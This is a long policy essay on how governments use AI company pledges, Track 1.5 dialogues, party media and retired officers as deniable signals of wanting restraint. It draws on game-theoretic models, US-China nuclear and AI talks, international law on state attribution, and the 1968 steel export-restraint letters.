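The example relies on punishment, but messages can be informative even when nobody punishes a lie. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of cheap talk between a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act. According to Trager's summary, they found that communication can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer.

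Suppose the strength of the home state's wish for limits on AI is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The observer wants to match its own restraint to that number, while the home state wants the observer's restraint to be 0.1 higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. The home state can't credibly report the exact number, because it would exaggerate, but it can credibly report whether the number is above or below 0.3. The observer then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.65 if the number is above 0.3 and 0.15 if it is below. A home state at exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie. If the home state wanted the observer's restraint to be 0.25 higher, even this crude message wouldn't be credible.

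Deniability doesn't weaken the message here, because the message never depended on a penalty. A company's pledge might therefore convey that its government wants some limits rather than almost none, though not how strict they should be. But if a state prefers speed for itself and wants its rival to slow down as much as possible, the two have too little in common for the message to be credible. The model also doesn't explain why the home state would use a company rather than have an ambassador deliver the message privately.

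People at home also hear a pledge, which gives it one advantage over a private assurance. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a sender who would lie to either of two audiences in private may tell the truth when both are listening. Suppose a government gains 2 if a rival believes it wants restraint. If its own investors and generals believe this, it loses 3 if it prefers speed but only 1 if it prefers restraint. In private talks with the rival, either kind of government would claim to want restraint. In public, the same claim would leave the government that prefers speed worse off by 1 and the one that prefers restraint better off by 1.

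Deniability can make a pledge a weaker signal of the government's intentions, because officials might hint to the rival that the state is behind it while assuring investors that it is only company policy. Observers should check what officials say about the pledge at home and give it less weight if they play it down.

#### When a less reliable message works better

Making a message less reliable can sometimes let two sides communicate when a clear message would fail. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) traces the idea to the game theorist Roger Myerson, whose example used a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. In a similar invented case, a home state is equally likely to prefer restraint or speed, and the observer can offer talks on limits, carry on as before, or race.

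| Observer's response | Value to a restraint-preferring state | Value to a speed-preferring state | Value to the observer if the state prefers restraint | Value to the observer if the state prefers speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer talks | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Carry on as before | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Race | −1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |

Suppose first that the observer always recognises a pledge that the state has sponsored. If only restraint-preferring states sponsored pledges, the observer would race against any state that did not. A speed-preferring state would then sponsor one too, because it prefers talks to a race. The observer would therefore learn nothing from the pledge and would carry on as before.

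Suppose the observer recognises the state's sponsorship only half the time and otherwise takes the pledge for ordinary corporate promotion. When the observer sees no sign of the state, there is still a one-in-three chance that the state prefers restraint and the observer missed its involvement. Racing is now too risky, so the observer carries on as before. A speed-preferring state wants this outcome most, so it has no reason to sponsor a pledge. Restraint-preferring states sponsor pledges and get talks half the time. Their average gain rises from 0 to 1, and the observer's rises from 2 to 2.25.

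Deniability helps in this case because the observer no longer treats a missing signal as proof of hostility. In a standard version of Crawford and Sobel's model, Blume and colleagues found that a small amount of noise can improve outcomes for almost every degree of conflict between sender and receiver. But their noise is accidental and occurs at a known rate, whereas a government can make its role in a pledge easier or harder to see. Noise also allows many equilibria, and rival governments may not settle on a helpful one.

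#### Secret backing that a rival can see

A government can hide its role from the public without hiding it from a rival's intelligence service. *Covert Communication* (Carson and Yarhi-Milo, 2017) used declassified documents to study Soviet and American covert interventions in Angola and Afghanistan. It found that adversaries and local partners noticed the secret military aid and drew conclusions about the sender's resolve. The aid was credible because the sender had spent resources it could not recover and had risked escalation by the other side and political trouble at home.

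O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, found the case studies persuasive but asked why covert action would not suggest weakness. A secret intervention usually involves less money and risk than an open one, and a leader who chooses it may be planning to back out if anyone finds out. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answered that some leaders cannot act openly, so observers compare the secret action with doing nothing. O'Rourke replied that of the 66 covert American attempts at regime change she counted during the Cold War, compared with six overt ones, most were cases where leaders could have invaded but did not think the stakes justified it.

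The same doubt applies to company pledges. If a treaty would fail in the legislature, an observer can reasonably compare the pledge with no promise at all. If the government could easily have made the promise itself, leaving it to a company suggests that it did not want to be bound. Pledges are also less convincing than covert aid, largely because shipping weapons is expensive and dangerous, while a government can encourage a company to promise restraint with a private phone call.

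The observer may want deniability as well. Suppose officials privately assure a rival that they stand behind a company's pledge. If the rival wants to ease an export control in return without revealing the assurance, it needs a public reason for the change. Cheng, Kim and Tam (2026), in *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability*, analysed secret messages whose recipient must be able to justify every resulting action using other information it already had. They proved that this requirement restricts communication exactly when that other information is "directional", meaning that it becomes steadily more or less likely as the truth changes. A company's pledge could give the rival a public reason to relax its controls, but it would be little help if the secret message had been a warning to tighten them.

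#### What tolerated leaks do for planted ones

Governments often speak through unnamed sources, and the American practice shows that these messages stay useful when readers can't tell them from real leaks. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen (2013) asked why the United States condemns leaks of classified information so strongly but rarely punishes them, with roughly a dozen prosecutions in 96 years. Part of his answer is that tolerating real leaks helps disguise plants, which are disclosures that the White House arranges but does not put its name to. If prosecutors pursued every unauthorised leak, readers would assume that any anonymous story that went unpunished came from the president.

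Pozen's example is the CIA's drone campaign in Yemen. Unnamed officials told reporters about the programme and said the Yemeni government had consented to the strikes. If the White House authorised these disclosures, as Pozen assumed for the sake of argument, it reassured people about the legality of the strikes without officially revealing Yemen's part in them. He also described a large grey area of "pleaks", between plants and leaks, where officials have some permission to speak but not clear approval.

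If companies often make pledges for commercial reasons, a pledge that officials arranged may not stand out. If a government punished every company that pledged without permission, the remaining pledges would look like official statements. Tolerating unauthorized pledges may therefore help a government deny that it arranged others.

But this cover makes each pledge less informative, because its likelihood ratio moves closer to 1. Skilled observers may also see through the cover by asking whom a message helps and whether the company usually talks that way. Pozen's theory is better at explaining how a government preserves deniability than why a rival should believe what it hears.

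### Where deniability ends in law

Pozen pointed out that under American freedom-of-information law, only an official disclosure stops the government from refusing to confirm or deny that it holds records on a policy. International law also has rules for when a private act counts as the state's own. The main ones are in the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001.

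Under article 8, a state is responsible for what a private group does if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The commentary discusses the contras, rebels whom the United States armed and financed against Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' violations of the laws of war, which would have required effective control of the operations in which the violations took place. By comparison, a minister who invites companies to a meeting and urges them to promise something has very little control over what they do.

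Article 11 covers a state that acknowledges private conduct and adopts it as its own. The best-known case is the militants' seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Iran's leaders then approved the occupation and decided to continue it, and the Court held that this made it an act of the Iranian state. Approval without such a decision is usually not enough. A president who praises a company's pledge has endorsed it but has not adopted it as the state's own.

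These articles determine who is responsible for a wrongful act, but a company that breaks a voluntary pledge usually violates no international obligation. The breach could matter under the articles only if the home state had itself made a promise, so an observer also needs to know when a state's statements are legally binding.

The International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006) sets out ten principles on when a declaration binds a state. A public declaration can do so if it shows a will to be bound. The speaker must have the power to commit the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that power by virtue of their office, and other representatives may have it within their own fields. The terms must be clear and specific, and if there is doubt, the obligation should be read narrowly. The state cannot arbitrarily revoke a binding declaration,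 particularly if others have relied on it.

The Commission took much of this from the *Nuclear Tests* judgments of 1974. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. In 1974 the French president and foreign minister said publicly that the tests would end. The Court held that these statements bound France, although France had signed no agreement and received nothing in return, and it saw no need to decide the rest of the case.

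A leader's statement does not bind a country just because the leader holds high office. In a 1986 judgment on the border between Burkina Faso and Mali, the International Court of Justice considered a remark Mali's president had made to a news agency about accepting the findings of a mediation commission. It found nothing in the words or the circumstances to suggest that he meant to bind Mali.

Encouraging a company to make a pledge does not by itself meet any of these tests, because the state has neither directed nor adopted the company's conduct, and no official has declared that the state will be bound. Instructing the company to pledge comes closer, because the act of pledging could then be attributable to the state under article 8, but the promise would still concern what the company will do. The same is true of the 2026 accord, even though the American president signed it and had the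 authority to bind the country.

The Commission noted that informal conduct, and in some situations even silence, can bind a state if others reasonably rely on it, but the ten principles cover only formal declarations. A rival that cut back its own AI programme because of a foreign company's promise would have a weak case against that company's government.

Governments can support pledges at moderate risk because legal responsibility is mostly a yes-or-no matter, while political blame comes in degrees. A government that praises a pledge and hosts the talks that produced it might raise attribution to between 0.4 and 0.8, the useful range in the earlier example, without taking on any legal obligation. A binding declaration would raise attribution close to 1. France could accept that in 1974 because the French state carried out the nuclear tests and could stop them itself. The same kind of declaration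 would be much riskier for a government that wants restraint but doubts that its AI companies will keep their word.

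## How do company pledges compare with Track 1.5 talks and other semi-official channels?

Governments had deniable ways of talking to rivals long before AI companies made pledges. They sent scholars and nominally off-duty officials to closed meetings, and they let party newspapers or retired generals say what a foreign minister would not. Diplomats call official talks Track 1. Track 2 talks involve no serving officials, and Track 1.5 talks mix private experts with serving officials who attend unofficially. People use the last two labels loosely, so telling them apart requires checking who attended as well as what the talks were called.

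### How a Track 1.5 meeting works

The China–US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue is among the best-documented cases. Roberts (2020), in *Taking Stock*, counted 22 meetings between 2004 and 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. A US Defense Department agency spent about $5 million on the series, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. Santoro and Gromoll, who had both taken part in many rounds, write in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020) that American think tanks organised the series with two Chinese partners, one affiliated with the military and the other with the foreign ministry.

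Before a meeting, the American organisers asked officials at the State and Defense Departments about timing, substance and the messages Washington wanted to convey. At the start of each round, they announced that everyone was speaking in a private capacity and that nobody should quote participants by name. American officials repeated this before presenting their papers. Santoro and Gromoll wrote that everyone still had to stay within certain limits. Afterwards, the organisers told the two departments what had happened. Both sides agreed on a short news release for the public, and a brief summary sometimes appeared on an American website.

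Reporting back is part of the purpose of such meetings. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) advised officials to take what they learn home to their agencies, and noted that they can also use the talks to test policy ideas before those ideas enter the official process. Roberts listed "a few trial balloons" among the things the American side had floated.

A government can therefore help shape what its delegates say, learn how the other side reacted, and still disown all of it. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast episode, the former American official R. David Edelman said that this kind of dialogue leaves governments with "total deniability" over the results.

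George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, worried that private initiatives would confuse other countries about where the United States stood. More than once, he had his officials tell a foreign government bluntly that Washington had played no part in a private initiative and was not backing it. *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), an essay by the Canadian scholar Peter Jones in Global Brief, quotes Shultz's account.

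Shultz's account suggests that a government can disown an unofficial initiative with a single message. If it regularly disowns the initiatives it dislikes, a rival can take its silence about the others as mild approval. A rival could test a company's pledge the same way, by privately asking the home state's diplomats whether the government backs it. The rival would learn nothing from a vague answer. If the diplomats flatly deny it, the rival would have good reason not to rely on the pledge, even if the government praises it in public.

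Jones also described what people in the field call the autonomy dilemma. Delegates with close ties to their government can get officials to consider new ideas, but they tend to repeat its positions. More independent delegates think more freely, but officials may ignore them. Similarly, a champion firm's pledge is more likely than a start-up's to reflect what its government wants, but also to contain wording that officials chose for foreign readers.

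### What the nuclear talks conveyed

The early meetings conveyed little. Chinese delegates arrived with prepared talking points, and it took three to five years before people trusted each other enough to explain themselves privately outside the main sessions. The two sides also found that they used the same words differently. To the Chinese, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so they looked alarmed when an American talked about strengthening it. Someone in a meeting can notice that alarm and explain the term, but a company that publishes a pledge may never learn that foreign officials misunderstood a word in it.

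Later meetings revealed much more. In 2008 the Americans learned that Chinese leaders had reviewed whether to keep, drop or attach conditions to the country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They also heard that Party leaders wanted to deal with any weakness in the nuclear force by improving its quality first, because a large increase in numbers would contradict China's "peaceful rise". Chinese delegates said repeatedly that Beijing would not seek parity with the United States.

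China then greatly expanded its nuclear arsenal. Public evidence that it was building more than 100 new missile silos appeared in June 2021, as Santoro noted in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022). The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) estimated the arsenal at about 600 warheads and expected it to reach 1,000 by 2030.

The delegates may still have described the policy of 2008 accurately, and leaders may have changed it later, which is the type shift that Patell and Guest warned about. Even 1,000 warheads would be fewer than the United States has deployed. The delegates had also told the Americans that China might deploy a larger and more varied force if necessary, and an American who remembered that condition would have been less surprised by the silos. But the Americans clearly learned more from the talks about the reasoning behind Chinese policy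 than about how long the policy would last.

Delegates' views can also differ from their leaders'. According to Roberts, the Chinese experts seemed unanimous that Beijing should accept an American invitation to official nuclear talks, but the Party rejected their advice. One Chinese participant complained that Beijing "was not listening to us". Treating the delegates' enthusiasm as the state's would have been the same mistake as treating a company's wishes as its government's.

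The Americans had trouble conveying reassurance too. Roberts judged that the Chinese heard American deterrence messages well, but widely dismissed the promise that US missile defences were not aimed at China. This fits Yoder's argument that reassurance is harder to convey than resolve. The Chinese experts could at least explain their objection, which was that China planned to retaliate with the few missiles that survived a first strike, and even a limited defence might stop those missiles. A critic of a company's pledge could publish a similar objection, but neither the company nor its government would have to answer. However, Washington did not change its assurances after hearing the Chinese objection in person.

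#### Who attended, and who stopped attending

Attendance at the talks was also evidence. Officers from China's nuclear missile force were absent from the first meetings, later sat silently against the back wall, and eventually came to the table and presented papers. None attended the 2019 meeting in Hawaii. Their absence may have been a protest against American sanctions, but Santoro and Gromoll thought trouble with customs and immigration was perhaps more likely. Such an absence, like officials' silence about a company's pledge, is hard to interpret without knowing who decided on it.

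Washington had always wanted the Track 1.5 meetings to lead to official talks. After many American requests, Chinese delegates began to argue that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones worked so well. The Americans had threatened not to accept Track 1.5 as a permanent substitute, and they ended their funding in 2019 partly to follow through. They took years to recognize that the dialogue had become a way for Beijing to look willing to talk without committing itself.

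#### The 2024 talks on Taiwan

Nuclear talks between the US and China resumed in a Shanghai hotel in March 2024, this time among scholars and former officials. *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024), a Reuters report published in Dawn, described the Chinese delegation as scholars and analysts, several of them former military officers. The Americans asked whether China might use or threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese delegates replied that they were "absolutely convinced" they could win such a war without them.

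That answer is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Americans had asked what China would do if it were losing. The Pentagon had said the previous October that China would consider nuclear use if defeat over Taiwan threatened Communist Party rule. The answer and the Pentagon's assessment could both be true. A delegate could point this out and ask again, which is the main advantage of talks over a published text.

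Outsiders have only the American account of the exchange, which two delegates gave to Reuters. The Chinese delegates and the defence ministry did not respond to questions. The State Department said it had known about the meeting but had not taken part. It added that informal talks could be beneficial but could not replace official negotiations, because the Chinese government closely restricts who knows about such matters. Even a sincere delegate may therefore not know the war plans.

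### What the cyber and AI talks added

Governments also used Track 1.5 and Track 2 meetings to discuss cyberspace when few of them had diplomats who understood it. EU Cyber Direct, a European cyber diplomacy project, reviewed a decade of these dialogues and concluded that they clarified each side's views, let participants signal concerns and sometimes helped lead to official agreements. Over the same period, harmful cyber activity by states and their proxies continued "largely unabated". The talks may have prevented some misunderstandings, but a state's participation was not evidence that it was holding back its hackers.

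The longest-running dialogue on AI between the two countries' security experts has a similar purpose. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began it in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Two foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, provided funding, and the delegations met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. A former Pentagon under secretary for policy led the American delegation, according to Brookings' record of a later event at which he spoke (2025). He held no office at the time, but Chinese participants could assume that he knew how Pentagon officials thought.

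In August 2024 the group published a shared glossary of AI terms. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped the two sides find where their perceptions of risk differed. A glossary was a sensible place to start after the trouble over "deterrence" in the nuclear talks.

Participants from both countries described similar worries. Edelman said that both feared terrorists or other private groups would use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and he thought it significant to hear from Beijing that the technology was moving faster than government. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, his Chinese counterpart, wrote that many experts on both sides shared concerns about where AI was heading. The matching accounts make these shared concerns more credible, but they are little evidence of whether either state prefers restraint, because a government can sincerely fear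 terrorists with AI and still want its own companies and armed forces to move at full speed.

#### When the companies came to the table

Few people from the AI industry attend these dialogues. China-US Focus carried a complaint that most participants are foreign policy and military professionals. In July and October 2023, however, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere sent scientists and policy experts to Geneva for confidential talks with people from Tsinghua and other Chinese state institutions. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024, and Il Sole 24 Ore summarised its report in *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*.

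Despite that headline, the largest Chinese companies, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, did not take part, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, which named the Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, as the convener. The American companies were therefore talking mainly to experts from state institutions, who were much closer to their government than the companies were to Washington. These experts could ask the companies what they planned to build, but the companies could only guess at Washington's intentions. The Americans did not hear from the Chinese firms whose models they worried about.

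A participant told the Financial Times that the organisers had briefed White House, British and Chinese officials in advance, so the American government evidently let the talks go ahead. Observers rarely have such direct evidence about a published pledge, which officials may have known nothing about. But the briefing shows only that the White House tolerated the talks, not that it supported restraint. Even a White House that wanted to race could have welcomed the meetings as an easy way to learn about Chinese AI.

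Companies also have reasons to say less in semi-official talks than diplomats would. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, warned that AI dialogues could spread knowledge about building dangerous systems or reveal how capable a country's systems are. A firm would also want to protect its trade secrets.

Chinese and Western groups have held a dozen unofficial AI discussions since 2023, according to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review. Some are not very private. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations holds an off-the-record dialogue that includes people from industry, but in October 2025 it published a *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* with the delegates' names. A published text like this is easier to compare with later conduct than a private remark, although neither government has agreed to it.

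Other channels are almost official. In August 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society held a "Track 1.5" dialogue in Beijing, with AI on the agenda. Feng (2026) reported in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* that about 40 people attended and that the head of the department gave a speech. Beijing would have trouble disowning a speech by a senior Party official that its own media had publicised, whereas Washington could easily disown remarks by the American visitors, who came from strategic and business circles.

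### Party newspapers and retired officers

A government can also speak through newspapers it controls. Chinese newspapers differ greatly in authority, and foreign analysts have long ranked them. In *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), Paul Godwin and Alice Miller found that in crises from the Korean War onwards, Beijing issued warnings through a carefully graded hierarchy of official protests, authoritative press comment and leaders' statements, and moved up it as a crisis grew worse. An editorial in People's Daily, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, ranks near the top of press comment. A signed column by a scholar ranks far lower, as does most of what appears in Global Times, a nationalist tabloid from the same publishing group.

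This ranking helps observers judge attribution, because Beijing knows that foreigners use it and can choose the level that suits its message. Company pledges have no comparable scale. However, a high rank does not show that a statement is sincere. Godwin and Miller studied threats, and a government that wants to seem peaceful can easily print a reassuring editorial.

Just before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, People's Daily described AI safety risks as a challenge shared by China and the United States. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported this alongside selected articles by Chinese scholars, and cautioned that the scholars' views were not official policy. The newspaper's comment was some evidence that the leadership wanted AI on the summit agenda, whereas a scholar may have been trying to persuade the leadership to put it there.

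Military officers sometimes go further than newspapers do. In July 2005 Zhu Chenghu, a serving Chinese general, told foreign journalists that China would have to use nuclear weapons if the United States attacked its territory with conventional missiles during a war over Taiwan. He stressed that this was his personal opinion. His statement contradicted China's official promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and foreigners could not be sure whether he was delivering a warning from the government or giving only his own view.

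Retired officers are even easier to disown, since they have no post to be dismissed from. They may still have friends in the ministry, but their knowledge becomes outdated, and they may enjoy the attention that alarming remarks bring. These doubts are weaker when an officer speaks at a long series of meetings. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who contributed to Roberts' volume, could describe how the Chinese delegation had grown and what it had objected to over 15 years.

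### The channels side by side

The ratings below are rough judgements based on these cases, and a particular pledge or meeting may differ from them.

| | Company pledge | Track 1.5 talks | Track 2 talks | Semi-official media | Retired officers speaking publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's closeness to the state | Low for a start-up, higher for a champion firm | High, since serving officials attend | Medium, often through former officials | High for a party editorial, low for a signed column | Medium, and falling with time since retirement |
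| Public or private | Public | Usually private | Usually private, though some groups publish joint texts | Public | Public |
| Chance to ask follow-up questions | Small | Good | Good | None | Some, at conferences |
| Specificity | Can be exact about products, but rarely covers state policy | Can be detailed, but seldom in writing | Detailed about ideas, weaker on current policy | Usually general | Varies widely |
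| Cost to the state of disowning it | Low, unless officials organised or signed it | Low, unless a senior official spoke on the record | Very low | High for an editorial, low for a column | Very low |
| Conflicting commercial motive | Strong | Weak | Weak, unless companies attend | Some, for papers that need readers | Some, from fees and publicity |
| Visible behaviour afterwards | Outsiders can check the firm's conduct | Outsiders can see what the state does, but not what its delegates promised | As for Track 1.5 | Outsiders can compare the text with state policy | Outsiders can compare the remark with state policy |

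Companies have a stronger commercial motive to exaggerate than participants in the other channels do, because a company may win customers by exaggerating its own wish for restraint, while a scholar gains little money by exaggerating her government's.

### Are talks or pledges better evidence?

Talks are better than pledges for finding out what a government would want under conditions that don't yet exist. A company makes its pledge now and on its own, so the pledge reveals almost nothing about a government that would accept limits only if its rival did too. In a meeting, an American delegate can ask whether Beijing would accept a cap on the largest models if Washington did, who in Beijing would object, and how China would want to check compliance. The answers aren't binding, but they are more persuasive if the Chinese delegate has thought about inspections.

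Repeated meetings also make bluffing harder. Delegates who saw each other twice a year learned to recognise when the other side was unusually confident, angry or confused. Chinese delegates began to disagree with each other in front of the Americans, which let the Americans see the internal debate. Lawyers and public relations staff usually remove any sign of disagreement from a company pledge before foreign readers see it.

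Supporters of pledges can answer that most of the evidence from semi-official talks stays in private reports. If a delegate's assurance turns out to be false, hardly anyone outside the room will know that he gave it. Pledges are public, so journalists, competitors and third countries can compare the wording with what the company does. They can also compare companies across borders, as Singer (2025) did in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. A public promise is sometimes more credible than a private one because it reaches investors and generals at home as well as the rival.

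Attending talks is also weak evidence of a preference for restraint. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, defended the AI dialogue as a source of "visibility into where China is going" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She also suggested that cutting off talks would make it harder to understand or exploit China's vulnerabilities. A state in a hurry to win would have good reason to attend talks for that kind of information, but much less reason to let its national champion cap the size of its models.

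The argument for pledges is convincing when a pledge restricts something the home government badly wants and outsiders can detect a breach. Few pledges meet both conditions. Even then, the company's later conduct is only indirect evidence about the government. For most pledges, an observer would probably learn more about the government from a few years of good Track 1.5 meetings. The nuclear record shows that such knowledge can become badly outdated, so the observer should also keep watching what the state builds.

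### When the two reinforce each other

An observer can combine evidence from company pledges and Track 1.5 talks. Suppose it starts with a 30% belief that the home state prefers restraint. A company then makes a pledge that is 1.5 times as likely if the state prefers restraint as if it does not, and a delegate at a Track 1.5 meeting makes a remark with the same likelihood ratio. If the pledge and the remark are independent given the state's preference, the observer can multiply the ratios. The odds then rise from 0.43 to 0.96, which corresponds to a belief of 49%.

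But one ministry may have both encouraged the company and briefed the delegate. If the remark only repeats what the ministry already arranged through the company, it adds nothing, and belief rises only to 39%. Double counting is a real risk in AI diplomacy because the community is small. Xiao Qian, for example, helps lead the Tsinghua side of the Brookings dialogue and also publishes articles on the same themes. Her articles and her remarks in the dialogue express the same expert's opinion.

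Talks add most when they give the observer something new to check. For instance, a company might promise to test whether its models could help someone build biological weapons. In a closed meeting, a foreign delegate could ask a delegate from the company's home country whether the government will require the same tests from other companies, which agency would run them and when it would hire the staff. If the agency starts hiring six months later, as the home delegate said it would, the delegate has correctly predicted a state action that costs money, and the pledge looks more like part of a policy. If nothing happens by the date given, either the home delegate was poorly informed or the plan has changed.

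A private remark can also weaken a pledge as evidence. If a well-connected delegate says the pledge is only for customers, that remark might be half as likely to come from a state that prefers restraint as from one that prefers speed. Combined with a pledge that is 1.5 times as likely to come from a state that prefers restraint, it would lower an observer's belief that the state prefers restraint from 30% before either signal to 24% after both.

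Officials can make the combination of a company pledge and delegates' unofficial assurances more convincing by repeating those assurances in an official meeting. Chinese and American officials had a chance to do this in September 2026, when they discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Repeating an assurance officially would give up some deniability, so a government that encouraged a pledge for show would have reason to avoid it. If an official refuses to repeat the assurance, that is mild evidence against it, though his government may simply be undecided.

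## Have private promises stood in for government commitments before?

In October 1935, the US State Department announced that Japanese manufacturers were limiting their shipments of cotton cloth to the Philippines, then an American protectorate. It described the limit as the manufacturers' own decision, but American officials had spent six months discussing it with the Japanese ambassador, and it appears in the memoranda of those talks as a "gentlemen's agreement". Judge Harold Leventhal recounted the episode in his dissent in *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. Henry A. Kissinger*, a 1974 D.C. Circuit case about a similar promise on steel.

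The Japanese government's role was not apparent from the 1935 announcement alone. Four later promises, on steel, nuclear tests, reactors and robots, are documented well enough to compare what the private party said with what its government did.

### The steel producers' letters

Foreign producers shipped about 1.2 million short tons of steel to the United States in 1957 and nearly 18 million in 1968. Senator Vance Hartke proposed a bill to cap imports at 9.6% of the American market. Tsao (1982), in *Economic Effects of Export Restraints*, a study for a US trade agency, wrote that West Germany and Japan offered in the summer of 1968 to limit their exports if Congress shelved the bill. Tsao's evidence for Japan's readiness was a press conference by the chairman of the Japanese steel exporters' association, so the study treated the industry's offer as the country's.

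President Lyndon Johnson's administration preferred a promise from the companies because compulsory quotas might have provoked retaliation. The State Department also advised that formal agreements would cause political trouble for the foreign governments and so damage their relations with Washington. The United States, the observer in this case, therefore helped the home governments stay in the background. American officials negotiated with the producers' associations from June to December.

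On 23 December 1968, the Japanese and European steel associations wrote to the US secretary of state that they intended to limit their shipments to the United States. Japan and the European Economic Community would each ship no more than 5.75 million net tons in 1969, down from 7.3 million and 7.1 million in 1968. The ceilings would rise by 5% a year until the end of 1971. President Johnson and the chairmen of two congressional committees welcomed the letters, and the committees recommended no compulsory quotas afterwards. In May 1972 the producers renewed the promise for three years, and British firms joined.

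Tsao compared the ceilings with what arrived in American ports, in millions of net tons. The EEC figures include Britain from 1972.

| Year | Japan: ceiling | Japan: actual | EEC: ceiling | EEC: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 5.75 | 6.25 | 5.75 | 5.20 |
| 1970 | 6.04 | 5.94 | 6.04 | 4.57 |
| 1971 | 6.34 | 6.91 | 6.34 | 7.16 |
| 1972 | 6.50 | 6.44 | 8.01 | 7.78 |
| 1973 | 6.66 | 5.64 | 8.09 | 6.51 |
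| 1974 | 6.83 | 6.16 | 8.30 | 6.42 |

Japan's producers exceeded their promised limit by almost 9% in the first year, then subtracted the excess from their limit for 1970. Both groups had a great deal of spare capacity in 1971 and exceeded their limits. Their promise had also depended on American restraint, and Tsao noted that the producers no longer felt bound after President Richard Nixon imposed a 10% surcharge on imports that August.

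Both groups stayed under their ceilings in 1972 and 1973, but GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 1974 that officials and industry representatives credited a cheaper dollar and strong demand for steel elsewhere. That makes their compliance weaker evidence of good faith. Tsao's statistical model, however, estimated that the ceilings reduced imports by a total of about 19 million net tons over the six years.

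The producers also got around the limits. They shipped 27% less steel in 1970 than in 1968 but earned about the same, $1.51 billion, because prices had risen and they had switched to expensive products such as stainless steel. The Japanese association had promised only to "try not to change greatly the product mix". The 1972 letters closed this loophole with separate limits for specialty steels.

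Restraint also helped Japanese firms charge more. They had been undercutting each other in the American market, selling at 20% to 25% below American prices. After the 1968 letters, they sold at about 10% below. GAO estimated that this raised the price of their 1969 shipments by between $109 million and $139 million. A firm that wants to end a price war therefore has its own reason to promise to sell less, whatever its government thinks.

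#### What the governments did

The home governments did little that outsiders could see. According to GAO, the steel arrangements caused them no special costs, because trade associations or cartels shared out the quotas and controlled the exports. But the FCO's *Entitlement of Hong Kong to generalized tariffs preferences* (1971) describes the European Community telling the Americans that it was illogical for the British Steel Corporation to keep refusing to join. Britain was then the largest supplier outside the arrangement. Its government controlled British Steel, so the corporation's signature in 1972 was probably better evidence of a government's wishes than any other signature.

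Washington could reasonably expect the producers to stay near the tonnages in their letters, but it could learn little from those letters about what Tokyo or the European capitals wanted. Even a government that disliked limits would have let its producers sign, because the likely alternative was a harsher American law. The threat of that law made a pledge likely whether or not the government favoured limits, which pushed the likelihood ratio in the earlier formula towards 1.

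Japan also accepted limits on textiles, but through an agreement between governments, and American officials could turn away any shipment over the quota. GAO found that the Japanese government spent about $375,000 a year on managing textile quotas and gave its textile industry about $766 million in grants and interest-free loans to make up for the limits. This spending shows how much Tokyo was willing to pay to stay on good terms with Washington, which the steel letters could not have shown. It doesn't prove that Tokyo wanted restraint, because Tokyo had agreed to the limits under heavy American pressure.

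#### What the judges called the letters

Consumers Union, an American consumer group, sued over the 1972 letters, arguing that the State Department had regulated foreign trade without following the procedures Congress had set. The court disagreed. Judge Carl McGowan wrote for the majority that the restraints were not presented as enforceable, either as contracts or as law, and that the executive branch had no way to penalize a producer that broke them. He described them as "a statement of intent on the part of the foreign producer associations", while a concurring judge called them "jawboning".

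Leventhal called the letters "solemn negotiated bilateral understandings". He noted that the producers had offered to consult with Washington about their promise, and asked why anyone would do that for a decision that was theirs alone. The letters also listed assumptions, including that the United States would not restrict steel imports itself. Leventhal thought the Japanese producers' willingness to make up for overshipments showed they feared some penalty.

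McGowan described what a court could enforce, and Leventhal described what the parties expected of each other. Both descriptions seem right. The judges disagreed about what the American government and the foreign producers had committed to, but neither judge treated the Japanese government as having promised anything. This fits the legal tests for when a statement binds a state.

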